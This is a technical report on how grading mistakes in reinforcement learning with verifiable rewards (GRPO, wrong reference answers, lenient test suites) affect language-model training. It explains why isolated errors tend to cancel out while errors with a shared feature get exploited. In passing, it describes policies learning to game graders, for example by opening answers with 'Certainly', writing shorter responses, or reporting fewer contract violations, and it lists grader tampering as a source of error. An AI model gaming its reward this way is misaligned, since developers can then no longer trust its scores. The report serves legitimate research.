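# Why isolated grading mistakes rarely become learned behavior in reinforcement learning

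## How a grading mistake enters reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts a problem several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use RLVR mostly for mathematics, where the program compares the final answer with a stored one, and for programming, where it runs the submitted code against a set of tests. Because no person has to judge each response, a wrong score usually enters training without anyone looking at it.

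Graders sometimes give wrong scores, because some stored answers contain errors and some broken programs pass their tests. When these mistakes have nothing in common, a model rewarded for a wrong answer seldom seems to learn a wrong lesson that it applies to other problems. The details of the training loop explain why.

### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy. For each problem, it assigns a probability to every possible response.

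1. The training software draws a batch of problems.
2. The policy writes several responses to each problem. Each response is a rollout, and the rollouts for one problem form a group. Sampling involves chance, so the rollouts in a group usually differ, and some may be right while others are wrong.
3. A grader (most papers call it a verifier) gives each rollout a reward of 1 or 0. In mathematics it does this by comparing the final answer with a stored reference answer.
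4. The algorithm turns the rewards into a push on the policy's parameters. Rollouts that did better than the rest of their group become more probable, and the others become less probable.

The loop then repeats with other problems and a slightly changed policy. The group of rollouts sampled for each problem is small. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, sampled four rollouts for each of 64 problems at every step, while Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, sampled sixteen per problem. Egashira and colleagues trained for one epoch, which is one full pass through the set of problems, and Zhu and Kang trained for three epochs on most of their mathematics sets. The number of epochs matters because a wrong stored answer affects grading again each time its problem is repeated.

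The size and direction of the push in step 4 come from a quantity called the advantage. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for this kind of training, the advantage of rollout i is

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

where r_i is the rollout's own reward, and the mean and standard deviation run over all the rewards in its group. In words, the formula measures how far a rollout's reward lies above or below what the policy typically earned on that same problem. Suppose the policy writes eight rollouts and the grader accepts two. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. A rare success therefore gets a strong push upwards, and each of the many failures gets a weak push downwards.

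If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. Groups with identical rewards are common even when the grader is correct, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors.

The formula calculates advantages only from rewards, so an incorrect rollout that mistakenly receives a reward of 1 gets the same advantage as a correct rollout in the same group.

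### False positives and false negatives

A grader can reward an incorrect response (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a false negative in which the policy answers 12/36, the reference answer is 1/3, and a rigid checker rejects the response even though the two are equal.

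The denominators of the false-positive and false-negative rates are easy to mix up. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) defines the false-positive rate as the share of truly incorrect responses that the grader accepts, and the false-negative rate as the share of truly correct responses that it rejects. If a set of tests accepts 5 out of 50 incorrect programs, its false-positive rate is 10 percent, regardless of how many correct programs it also grades. "Correct" here normally refers only to the final answer. Gupta and Joshi point out that this is a choice, because someone who wanted to reward valid reasoning would also count a right answer reached through faulty steps as a false positive.

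A wrong reference answer produces both errors at once. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) gives an example from SVAMP, a collection of arithmetic word problems. Allan brought 5 balloons to the park and Jake brought 6, then Jake bought 3 more at the park. The question is how many balloons Jake brought. The correct answer is 6, but SVAMP lists 9. A grader that relies on this entry gives 0 to every rollout that answers 6 and 1 to any rollout that adds the 3 and answers 9. The paper treats SVAMP as a benchmark for testing finished models, but training sets also contain wrong answers. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes how a model was trained for advanced science and mathematics questions, reports that some of the original answer keys were incorrect or inconsistent and that the project built a filter to catch them before training began.

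In programming, the typical mistake is a test suite with too few tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) uses MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each. Task 806 asks for the length of the longest run of capital letters in a string. The dataset's reference solution has a bug that overwrites the running maximum instead of keeping the larger value, so it returns 0 for the string "Aaa" when the right answer is 1. If every test string happens to end with its longest run of capitals, the last overwrite leaves the right number in place and the buggy program passes. That coincidence is plausible with only three tests, and a policy that writes the same bug would then receive a reward of 1.

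Adding more tests does not always fix this. MBPP+, an extended version of the collection, has about a hundred tests per task, but its expected outputs for task 806 came from the buggy solution. Zhang found that 48 of the 102 tests for that task have wrong expected outputs, so a correct program fails, which is a false negative.

### Three kinds of error

The way a grader's errors are distributed matters a good deal for training, but an error rate doesn't show it. Three graders could each accept 2 percent of all incorrect responses for different reasons. The first accepts them at random. The second has sound tests for most problems, but for one problem in fifty its tests are so weak that any response passes. The third accepts any response that contains a certain word, which happens to appear in 2 percent of the policy's incorrect responses. The three have the same false-positive rate on a fixed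 set of responses, but they would affect a policy in training quite differently.

A grader that errs by chance produces resampled noise, flipping rewards at random with a new draw each time. The same response to the same problem may earn 1 today and 0 tomorrow. Theoretical papers often use this model because it keeps the algebra simple. Cai and colleagues assume two fixed error rates, one for right answers marked wrong and one for wrong answers marked right, that do not vary with the problem or the response. They acknowledge that real errors can depend on content, and they treat the two rates as averages over those varying errors. With this kind of noise, enough attempts at any problem will still show which answer is right. If a grader flips one reward in ten, and the stored answer to the balloon problem is right, the answer 6 earns a reward nine times in ten and the answer 9 once in ten.

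An isolated error is a mistake on one problem that recurs whenever the grader scores that problem and shares no detectable feature with other mistakes. The stored answer of 9 is such an error, as long as the other wrong entries in the collection are wrong for unrelated reasons. On its own problem, the error is systematic. The answer 6 earns 0 on every visit, so more sampling only repeats the error. Zhang makes the same point about weak tests, which give "a standing reward for a specific wrong program on a specific task" that does not average out as coin flips do.

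The randomness appears only across problems. Knowing that the balloon entry is wrong doesn't help predict which other entry is wrong, or in what way. One stored answer is too high because somebody added an extra number, another has a misplaced sign, and a third belongs to a different question. Across the thousands of problems a policy trains on, the mistakes have no common direction.

A shared-feature error is one of a group of mistakes that are predictable from some property of the problem or the response. The rejected 12/36 is an example, because a checker with that fault rejects every unreduced fraction, and a policy can learn to reduce its fractions. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of mathematics graders that found another example, a checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or more.

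*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a 2026 paper, describes an isolated grading mistake and a systematic one in software that evaluates an AI agent's review of contracts. The isolated mistake was an authoring accident in a single test case, which required the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal compliance violation. The systematic mistake came from a bug in the software that turned human feedback into labels. Whenever a certain string was missing from the metadata, the software labelled the clause as compliant, even where the human reviewer had written that it was not, so all the resulting errors hid violations. The paper concerns evaluation, not reinforcement learning, but a policy rewarded on those labels would earn more reward by reporting fewer violations in every contract, whereas the full stop case would teach it nothing it could use on the next contract.

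So whether an error is isolated depends as much on the rest of the dataset as on the error itself. In the balloon problem, the stored 9 is what one gets by adding up Jake's numbers without reading the question closely. If a careless annotator had made the same mistake on several hundred problems, each entry would look like a single slip, but together they would reward a habit of adding whatever numbers the text attaches to a name.

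The source of an error gives a rough clue to how many problems it affects. Gupta and Joshi list four places where errors enter the loop: the reference answers or labels; the step that extracts the final answer, along with the grader's settings; the checker, test suite or judging model; and any access that lets the policy tamper with its grader. A wrong reference usually affects one problem, while a fault in the extraction step applies to all of them. Test suites fall in between because each programming task has its own, and a gap in one may not recur in others.

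### Why "random" and "systematic" are not enough

Most of the literature divides grading errors into random noise and systematic errors. Egashira and colleagues define these most carefully. An error is random noise if its probability depends only on whether the response is actually correct, and systematic if it is a function of the problem and the response. Researchers usually simulate random noise by flipping rewards with a fixed probability. The error rates of random noise stay the same throughout training, while those of systematic errors can drift because the policy may learn to trigger or avoid the errors.

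Under these definitions the balloon entry is systematic, since it depends on this problem and on the answer 9. But the systematic errors that Egashira and colleagues built for their experiments all followed rules that applied across problems. Their graders wrongly accepted responses that contained a keyword, came numerically close to the right answer or fell within a certain range of lengths, and wrongly rejected answers in a given format or in English. The policy also saw each arithmetic problem only once, so an error confined to one problem could not recur. Their experiments therefore provide a great deal of evidence about errors triggered by shared features but very little about isolated errors, even though both count as systematic.

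The two-way split can therefore mislead in either direction. Calling the wrong balloon answer "systematic" may lead someone to expect the severe damage that Egashira and colleagues found for some keyword rules, while calling it "random" may lead them to expect that it will average out with more sampling, which never happens on that problem. Zhu and Kang object to the second inference because rule-based graders are deterministic and wrong annotations depend on the question, and experiments with coin flips imitate neither. Gupta and Joshi come closest to identifying the middle case. They keep the two-way split, but when they sort the training results, they separate out systematic errors that the policy cannot exploit and conclude that these behave much like noise.

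### Three things a mistake can leave behind

A wrong reward could change the policy in three ways, and it is easy to run them together.

A grading mistake could teach the policy a behavior that it then uses on other problems. When Egashira and colleagues rewarded every response containing the word "Certainly", the policy began opening its answers with that word across problems. People who worry about faulty rewards usually have this outcome in mind.

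The mistake could also lead to memorization, in which the policy learns a response to one particular problem and nothing else changes. Such a policy would answer 9 to the question about Jake and still add and subtract correctly everywhere else. The effect is familiar from supervised training, where a model learns directly from labelled examples. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), a study of classifiers, notes that a model which has fitted a wrong label predicts that label with little apparent error, so checks based on the model's predictions or confidence miss the mistake.

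A grading mistake could also make the policy learn more slowly or end up less accurate without teaching it a recognizable error, because part of its training changed it in useless ways. Researchers usually measure this general loss with held-out accuracy, the policy's accuracy on problems kept out of training and scored by a better grader. A bad habit lowers held-out accuracy too, so telling the two apart requires checking whether the same error recurs in the policy's responses.

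This report examines the claim that isolated errors mostly produce this general loss. Such errors may still be harmful, and how much they reduce accuracy is disputed. The claim also doesn't cover every training run. A policy that returns to the same problem many times may memorize the wrong answer, and mistakes that the dataset's creators see as unrelated may share a feature that the policy can detect.

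## What one mistaken reward does on its own problem

A mistaken reward has to change how the policy answers the problem on which it occurs before it can affect anything else. GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of rollouts, so the effect depends on which rollouts the grader accepts and which it rejects. With many mistakes, every rollout in the group gets the same reward, so GRPO learns nothing from that group.

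Take a group of eight rollouts, of which the grader accepts k. When k is neither 0 nor 8, the advantage formula gives only two values: √((8 − k)/k) for each accepted rollout and −√(k/(8 − k)) for each rejected one. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the update from the whole group is then

update = σ × (accepted direction − rejected direction), with σ = √(k(8 − k)) / 8

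A rollout's direction is the change in the policy's parameters that raises that rollout's probability fastest. The formula takes the average direction of the accepted rollouts, subtracts the average direction of the rejected ones, and multiplies the difference by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards. With eight rollouts, σ is largest, at 0.5, when the grader accepts four, and it is zero when the grader accepts none or all of them.

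### A wrong reference answer

In the balloon problem, the right answer is 6 but the stored answer is 9. If all eight rollouts answer 6, none matches the stored answer, so every reward is 0, every advantage is 0, and the problem doesn't change the policy. A correct stored answer wouldn't have changed it either, because all eight rollouts would have earned 1 and the advantages would still have been 0.

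When the policy is unsure and a wrong reference matches none of its answers, the policy misses a chance to improve on that problem but doesn't learn anything false. If four rollouts answer 6 and four answer 8, a correct reference of 6 gives the first four an advantage of +1 and the others −1. The wrong reference gives all eight an advantage of zero.

Now suppose one rollout answers 9 and the other seven answer 6. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the 9 gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each 6 gets about −0.38. The seven negative advantages together equal the positive one in size. If two of the seven had answered 8 instead, they would also have received −0.38, so the update favors the 9 over every other sampled answer, right or wrong.

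A single answer that matches the reference produces a fairly large update, with a multiplier two-thirds as large as that of an evenly split group. The update is this large partly because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, a variant of the algorithm, omits that division, so the lone answer of 9 would get +0.875 and each answer of 6 would get −0.125. The multiplier then becomes σ², which for a single match is 44 percent of its maximum.

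The mistaken reward reinforces each wrong answer less when the policy already gives that answer often. With four 9s and four 6s, each 9 gets an advantage of +1 and each 6 gets −1. With seven 9s and one 6, each 9 gets only +0.38, while the 6 gets −2.65. With eight 9s, every advantage is zero, so the stored error has no effect on the policy.

### A check that is too lenient

If a test suite is so weak that it accepts all eight programs in a group, every reward is 1 and every advantage is 0. The group therefore doesn't push the policy toward writing either correct or broken programs. The advantages are also all 0 when a reference answer is wrong and no rollout matches it.

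Other test suites catch some bugs and miss others. Suppose the policy writes three correct programs, two with a bug that the tests miss, and three that crash. An accurate grader would accept only the three correct programs, giving each of them +1.29 and each of the other five −0.77. The weak suite also accepts the two buggy programs, so they and the correct programs each get +0.77, and the crashing programs each get −1.29.

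The mistaken reward raises the advantage of the buggy programs from −0.77 to +0.77, but this only makes it equal to the advantage of the correct programs. The correct programs receive 60 percent of the total positive advantage in this group, because three programs are correct and two have the bug. The policy learns to avoid crashes but doesn't learn to avoid the bug.

The situation is worse if only incorrect programs pass, because all the reinforcement then goes to the error. This can happen because the policy wrote no correct program or because the tests contain errors. The MBPP+ tests for task 806, for example, accept the reference solution's bug and reject correct programs. If two of the eight programs in a group have the bug and the other six fail, each buggy program gets +1.73 and every other program gets −0.58, including any that are correct. Only an experiment can show how often such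 groups occur.

### How often the policy hits a wrong reference

A wrong reference can only reward an answer that the policy actually writes. If each rollout has a probability p of giving that answer, the chance that it appears at least once among eight rollouts is 1 − (1 − p)^8. The same calculation works for other group sizes:

| Probability per rollout | 4 rollouts | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
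|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.01 | 3.9% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 0.1 | 34.4% | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |

Larger groups sample a rare answer more often, but an answer that appears only once gets less weight. The multiplier σ for a single appearance falls from 0.33 in a group of eight to 0.12 in a group of 64.

For groups of eight, σ averaged over many visits is about 0.003 when p is 0.001, 0.026 when p is 0.01, and 0.21 when p is 0.1. For a problem that the policy gets right half the time, the average is 0.46. So a wrong reference that the policy matches once in a hundred attempts produces, on average, an update about one-eighteenth as large as a good training problem does.

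An arbitrary wrong reference therefore usually has no effect. If the balloon entry contained the answer to another question, say 4,371, the policy would almost never write it. The stored 9 is more dangerous because a weak policy might well misread the problem in the way that produces it. A stronger policy might never do so, and the same entry would then be harmless. A wrong reference is also more likely to be matched when there are few possible answers. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a policy that guesses at random has a 90 percent chance of choosing any given wrong option at least once in eight attempts.

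The share of wrong references in a dataset can therefore be a poor guide to their share of the training signal. Bay and Yearick used one model's success rates on the 215,608 problems in the Big-Math collection to estimate how often all the rewards in a group are the same. With eight rollouts per group, their estimate was 44 percent. In *Where Groups Split*, Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) counted such groups during actual training on mathematics and found slightly more, 54 percent for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 47 percent for one with 4 billion.

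Suppose that 10 percent of references are wrong, and that 56 percent of the groups with correct references are mixed. If the policy's answer matches each wrong reference with probability 0.01, wrong references account for only about 1.5 percent of the groups that contribute to the policy update. If the probability is 0.1, their share is about 10 percent.

### Active and inactive labels

In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong reference answer an inactive noisy label if the current policy has zero probability of producing it, and an active noisy label otherwise. A label can change from one type to the other as the policy changes during training.

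Taken literally, the definition would make almost every wrong reference active, since a language model gives some tiny probability to nearly any string. It is more useful to call a reference active only if the model's probability of producing it is large enough to matter with eight rollouts, and the paper's experiments in effect do this. Yang and colleagues made inactive labels by replacing correct answers with strings the model was unlikely to write, and active labels by using wrong answers it had just produced. They didn't choose the wrong answers in advance because even fairly likely answers sometimes fail to appear. If 400 problems each have a wrong label that the policy gives half the time, the chance that eight rollouts per problem produce all 400 labels is only about 21 percent.

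Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, was trained on 800 mathematics problems with eight rollouts each, then tested on six mathematics benchmarks. Its average accuracy before training was 24.8 percent. Training with 90 percent inactive labels raised this to 36.2 percent, although only 80 problems still had correct answers. Training with 90 percent active labels lowered it to 21.7 percent.

That difference is large and in the direction expected from the arithmetic. But with 50 percent wrong labels, the two types gave almost the same result, 36.1 for inactive and 35.5 for active. So whether a wrong label is active doesn't by itself determine how much accuracy falls. The comparison also has no run in which every label was correct, so it is hard to tell how much the inactive labels lowered accuracy.

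### Training with every label wrong

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Exploration to Exploitation*, tested how well models that handle both images and text tolerate wrong labels, again with eight rollouts per problem. They suggest that GRPO has a "self-gating effect". If all the rollouts for a problem give the right answer but the label is wrong, they all get a reward of zero, and the group produces no update.

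In one task, the model located an item in a screenshot. Xu and colleagues made wrong labels by moving the target box to a random place where it didn't overlap the original. In the other, the model identified the breed of a cat or dog from 37 possibilities, and a wrong label was a different breed picked at random.

| Task | Before training | All labels wrong | Half wrong | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
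| Locating screen items | 70.6% | 71.0% | 76.2% | 82.2% |
| Identifying breeds | 59.2% | 54.7% | 68.5% | 70.7% |

Training only on wrong labels left accuracy on the screenshots almost unchanged, as would be expected if the model rarely pointed inside the misplaced boxes. Accuracy on the breeds fell by 4.5 points. A model is more likely to guess a random wrong breed by accident than to point inside a random box, especially if the wrong breed looks like the right one. But the breed training also made 24 passes through its examples, compared with four for the screenshots, and it lacked the penalty that kept the screenshot model from drifting far from its starting point. Either difference could have contributed to the drop.

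Xu and colleagues hypothesize that self-gating explains part of this robustness, but they measured accuracy and didn't count how many groups had uniform rewards. They also repeated the screenshot experiment with different coordinate formats and image sizes, and found similar results. This makes their data preparation a less likely explanation for the robustness, but it doesn't show that uniform groups are the cause.

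In another of their experiments, a text model trained on 500 school mathematics problems with every label wrong improved from 77.2 to 80.4 percent, close to the 81.4 percent it reached with correct labels. Its accuracy would have stayed the same if no group had produced an update, so some groups must have. The policy could have changed because some answers happened to match the wrong labels, or because a separate reward was given for following the required output format.

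### When uniform groups still produce a push

The zero in the formula depends on how the trainer calculates rewards. Bay and Yearick's result covers the effect of right-or-wrong rewards on the first step after sampling. It leaves out the penalty that many GRPO runs apply when the policy drifts from a reference model. That penalty can still change the parameters when every reward is the same, but it doesn't depend on what the grader accepted.

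A wrong reference can have more effect when training uses a second reward. *LightningRL* (2026), a paper on language models that generate several tokens at once, combines rewards for accuracy and speed. When every rollout in a group is wrong, the speed reward alone decides the advantages, and the paper reports that this often leads the policy to exploit that reward. If a wrong reference caused eight correct solutions to be graded as wrong, training would favor the fastest of them. The update would no longer be zero, but it still wouldn't favor the stored wrong answer.

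The added push may also be useful. *Prism-GRPO* (2026), which concerns models that control robots, deliberately adds a score for the quality of each attempt so that groups whose attempts all have the same outcome still produce a learning signal. The paper argues that this helps the robot succeed, but the argument depends on the quality score favoring the same changes as success does.

Some algorithms don't compare a rollout with its group. Bay and Yearick mention a variant that compares each reward with a fixed constant. Eight rewards of 0 can then make all eight rollouts less likely. If the reference answer were wrong and no rollout matched it, training would discourage correct answers every time the problem came up.

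### Filtering out uniform groups

Many training systems try to avoid using updates on uniform groups. *DAPO* (2025), a paper on an open reinforcement learning system, introduced dynamic sampling, a method that discards groups whose rewards are all 0 or all 1 and continues sampling until the batch contains only mixed groups. According to *Reinforce-Ada* (2025), a paper on how to distribute rollouts among problems, DAPO finds replacements by drawing new batches of problems.

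When a problem has a wrong reference, this kind of filtering removes the group if no rollout matched the reference and keeps it if some rollout did. The removed groups weren't changing the policy anyway, so the share of mistaken groups among those that do change it stays the same. In the earlier example, it would still be 1.5 percent.

However, each update draws on more problems. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), a paper on a model for Chinese school mathematics, reports generating up to three to nine times more samples per batch. If the number of updates is fixed, this extra sampling means more passes through the dataset, which give the policy more chances to match each wrong reference answer.

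Filtering has a stronger effect if the software resamples the same problem. Ellison and colleagues describe a version that redraws a uniform group up to a set limit. This can find a rare success when the reference is correct, but when the reference is wrong, correct answers always earn zero and the search can succeed only by finding the wrong answer that matches it. If the policy gives that answer with probability 0.01, drawing up to ten groups of eight instead of one raises the chance of finding it from 7.7 to 55 percent.

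*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the average number of rollouts needed to obtain at least one accepted and one rejected response as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1. This is about 10 rollouts when p is 0.1, 100 when it is 0.01 and 1,000 when it is 0.001. Most arbitrary wrong references would therefore have no effect if the software redrew only a modest number of times. Without a limit, it would keep redrawing until it rewarded the error.

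*Reinforce-Ada* takes a related approach by giving more rollouts to problems with low pass rates. A wrong reference answer can produce a low pass rate even when the policy always solves the problem correctly, so many of the extra rollouts could go toward finding an answer that shouldn't be rewarded. These effects follow from the sampling rules, but their size in real training is still unknown.

Filtering also strengthens the average push on the responses that remain. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) shows that when fewer than half of responses pass, dynamic sampling does this more for rejected responses than for accepted ones. At such pass rates, a rejected response is more likely than an accepted one to come from a uniform group, where its advantage is zero, so removing those groups raises the average more for rejected responses. With a wrong reference, the rejected responses include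 the correct answers. Filtering doesn't change the push against a correct answer within a mixed group, but it raises the average push against correct answers by removing the many that received none.

Choosing problems before the main training run can have the opposite effect. Ellison and colleagues first train a copy of the model briefly on 512 problems, then give more weight to problems whose pass rate has risen and that are likely to produce mixed groups. If a problem's reference answer is wrong and the policy never matches it before or after this trial, the problem gets the minimum weight, and the main run samples it a quarter as often as under uniform sampling.

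## Why the effect does not spread to other problems

A wrong reference answer changes the policy only when some rollout matches it. Because the policy uses the same parameters for every problem, an update that makes the answer 9 more likely on the balloon problem also slightly changes the policy's answers to other problems. These side effects mostly don't build up, because each update adds together the gradients from many problems, and the sum is large only in directions that many of them share.

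### Adding up the pushes

A push is a vector, a list with one number for each parameter that gives the direction and size of that parameter's change. GRPO adds the vectors from all the problems in a batch and moves the parameters in the direction of the sum.

Suppose 100 problems have mistaken rewards, and each mistake adds an error vector of length 1. If all 100 vectors point the same way, their sum has length 100. But a language model has billions of parameters, and in a space with that many dimensions, two unrelated vectors are nearly always close to perpendicular. The squared lengths of perpendicular vectors add up, as in Pythagoras' theorem, so the sum of 100 unrelated error vectors has a squared length of about 100 and a length of only about 10.

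Correct rewards produce vectors that partly agree, since a skill such as reading the question carefully helps on many problems. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, give a general formula. For n vectors of length 1,

length of sum = √(n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

where ρ is the average cosine between pairs of vectors: 1 if they all point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In a model with 4 billion parameters, they measured an average cosine of about 0.022 between correct pushes, on problems that the model usually got right. Two such pushes are almost perpendicular, but the slight agreement adds up. The sum of 5,000 of them has a length of about 745, compared with 71 if they were unrelated.

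The 100 unrelated errors therefore amount to 1.3 percent of the correct push, while 100 identical errors would amount to 13 percent. If the numbers of errors and correct pushes both increase tenfold, the unrelated errors fall to 0.4 percent and the identical ones stay at 13 percent. The calculation assumes that the policy hardly changes while the vectors add up. This is reasonable for one batch, but the calculation is only a rough guide to a whole run.

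*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) illustrates the same effect with toy vectors. Each training example has one coordinate of its own and one that all the examples share. With three examples, the vectors are (1, 0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Their sum is (1, 1, 1, 3), so the shared coordinate is three times as large as each of the others.

### No feature to generalize from

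The policy could earn the balloon problem's mistaken reward on other problems only if there were a shared feature, meaning a property that predicts where else such a reward is available and that the policy can detect in the problem or produce in the response. An isolated error has no shared feature because only the identity of the problem predicts the mistake.

A reward for answering 9 could change the policy in several ways. It could make the policy more likely to answer 9 to this question about Jake, which earns no reward on other problems. It could make the policy more likely to answer 9 to any question, but that would rarely be rewarded because nearly every other problem has a different reference answer. Or it could make the policy more likely to add up all the numbers that the text attaches to a name. That habit would affect other problems, and the update from the balloon problem may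 well reinforce it somewhat.

Correct grading on the other problems stops the habit from growing. Suppose that in 200 of them the policy might also add numbers it should leave out, and that their reference answers are correct. Whenever some rollouts in a group make that error and others don't, the ones that do get negative advantages. Training on up to 200 problems then discourages the habit, while training on only one encourages it. If no other training problem tested the habit, nothing would oppose it and a small bias could survive, though no other grading mistake would reinforce it.

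Even a feature that many problems share doesn't always produce a learned behavior. Egashira and colleagues trained models with graders that accepted any response containing a chosen sequence of three tokens (words or parts of words). Some sequences were rare at the start and appeared mainly in worse-than-average responses. These became rarer still during training and didn't affect final accuracy, even though the grader rewarded them on every problem. Sequences that were common from the start could do far more damage. In another experiment, the grader consistently gave false positives that the policy could hardly exploit, and these only delayed learning.

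### Earlier evidence from supervised learning

Researchers first used this argument to explain why image classifiers tolerate wrong labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognize handwritten digits and added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. The best network still classified more than 90 percent of the test images correctly. They suggested that the gradients from random labels roughly cancel within a batch, while those from correct labels add up. Networks trained with larger batches tolerated more noise, which is consistent with this explanation.

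In most of these experiments, the same image appeared many times with different labels, which is closer to resampled noise than to isolated errors. Rolnick and colleagues also ran a version that used each image only once, with correct labels on 2,500 images and wrong labels on others, and the results were nearly the same. The number of correct labels still mattered a great deal, and noisier datasets needed more of them. For a given amount of data, clean labels always gave better results.

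Reinforcement learning also tolerates wrong answers only up to a point. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) describes a test on roughly 1,200 mathematics problems, some with answers made wrong by shifting them by random amounts of up to 10 and randomly changing their signs. Training still worked well with 60 percent of the answers wrong. With 90 percent wrong, the model did worse than one trained on a single correctly labelled problem, even though about 120 correct answers remained, so the wrong answers themselves must have done some harm.

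*Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) proposed cancelling gradients as a general explanation for why neural networks generalize. It argued that training changes the network most in ways that help many examples at once, because gradient directions shared across examples add up and those specific to one example don't.

The hypothesis isn't settled. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) reports that later experiments by Chatterjee and Zielinski further supported the link between aligned gradients and generalization, but also showed that the link is complicated.

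### Majority votes as wrong reference answers

Wilson and colleagues measured the cancellation directly in language models while studying why a policy can learn from its own majority vote almost as well as from correct reference answers. In this kind of training, the most common answer in a group serves as that group's reference. If the policy usually gets a problem wrong, the reference for that problem is wrong too.

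These wrong references resemble isolated errors because each one belongs to a single problem. There were many of them, since the majority answer of the main model, Qwen3-4B-Base, was right on only 34 percent of the problems at the start of training.

Wilson and colleagues trained this model twice from the same starting point, once with correct references and once with majority votes. Both runs used the same mathematics problems in the same order, with 256 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. They also stored a compressed gradient for every response. A GRPO update is a sum of these gradients weighted by the advantages, so they could calculate the update any other reward would have produced from the same responses. They repeated these calculations, without the full training runs, on two other Qwen models and two Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

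They then divided each majority-vote update into two parts:

majority-vote update = (1 − β) × correct update + misdirection

Here β is the shrinkage, the fraction of the correct update that is missing. Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate. The rest of the error is the misdirection, which is perpendicular to the correct update, so only it moves the policy in a different direction.

The length of the misdirection, relative to that of the correct update, depends on how closely the errors agree with one another. Suppose 10 percent of references are wrong, each error vector is as long as a correct push, and correct pushes have an average cosine of 0.022. The paper's formula then gives these ratios:

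| Problems added together | Unrelated errors | Errors with an average cosine of 0.045 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 256 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 1,024 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

In a batch of 64, unrelated and weakly related errors cause similar amounts of misdirection. As the batch includes more problems, the misdirection from unrelated errors keeps shrinking, while the misdirection from weakly related errors levels off at about 0.14. A higher share of wrong references raises all the figures, but the misdirection from unrelated errors still shrinks toward zero.

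The measured errors were nearly unrelated, with an average cosine in Qwen3-4B-Base between 0.0002 and 0.0004, about the same as for a completely random reward. The misdirection fell from 0.43 times the length of the correct update in the first batch to 0.24 times after 20 steps. By then the shrinkage was only 2 percent, and the majority-vote update pointed about 14 degrees away from the correct one.

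Much of the remaining angle came from the limited number of problems in a batch. Even two updates based on correct references had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84, depending on the model, when they came from different halves of the problems. After correcting for this sampling noise, Wilson and colleagues estimated that the cosine between the majority-vote update and the correct one was 0.997 to 1.013 in all five models. Values above 1 are possible here because these are estimates, not true cosines.

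### How little a problem affects its own answers

A wrong reference does not seem to dominate even the answers to its own problem. Wilson and colleagues measured how much the whole batch changed the policy's output on a problem and compared this with the change made by that problem's own gradient. With 64 problems in the batch, the problem's own gradient accounted for 0.18 to 0.83 percent of the change in the three models tested. With 128 problems, it accounted for about 0.1 percent in the two Qwen models.

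The share is larger in small batches. It was between 3 and 30 percent with eight problems, and was under 1 percent for all three models only with 64 or more. These percentages also understate the push, because the measure of change grows with the square of the step. In the paper's check, making the step ten times smaller reduced the measured change a hundredfold. If we take square roots, a problem's own gradient accounts for roughly 4 to 9 percent of the size of the shift in a batch of 64.

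The rest of the batch usually moved the policy in a useful direction. The first batch contained 76 problems on which the majority answer was wrong but some rollouts were right. Wilson and colleagues calculated that the majority-vote update would still make correct answers more likely on 82 percent of them. Nearly all of this improvement came from other problems, and it was almost exactly as large as it would have been with correct references.

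The model also improved on problems outside the training set. Before training, its majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard test problems. After 20 steps of training on majority votes, it was right on 13 of those 66, or about 20 percent, whereas random variation between samples would change about 7 percent. Only 3 of the 68 answers that had been right became wrong. The policy learned something useful from the batch as a whole, even though many of the references were wrong.

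### Random flips and flips by a common rule

Wilson and colleagues also compared scattered errors with related ones at the same error rate. Using a fixed set of responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, they flipped some of the correct rewards at random in one version. In the other, they flipped the same share by a rule that rejected the longest correct responses and accepted the shortest incorrect ones. The table gives the estimated cosine between each version's update and the correct update.

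| Share of rewards flipped | At random | By response length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Flipping grades at random didn't change the expected direction of the update, although the estimate at 30 percent was too noisy for a confidence interval. Flipping grades based on response length changed the direction sharply, and at about 30 percent the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction. The policy could earn these mistaken rewards on any problem by writing shorter responses.

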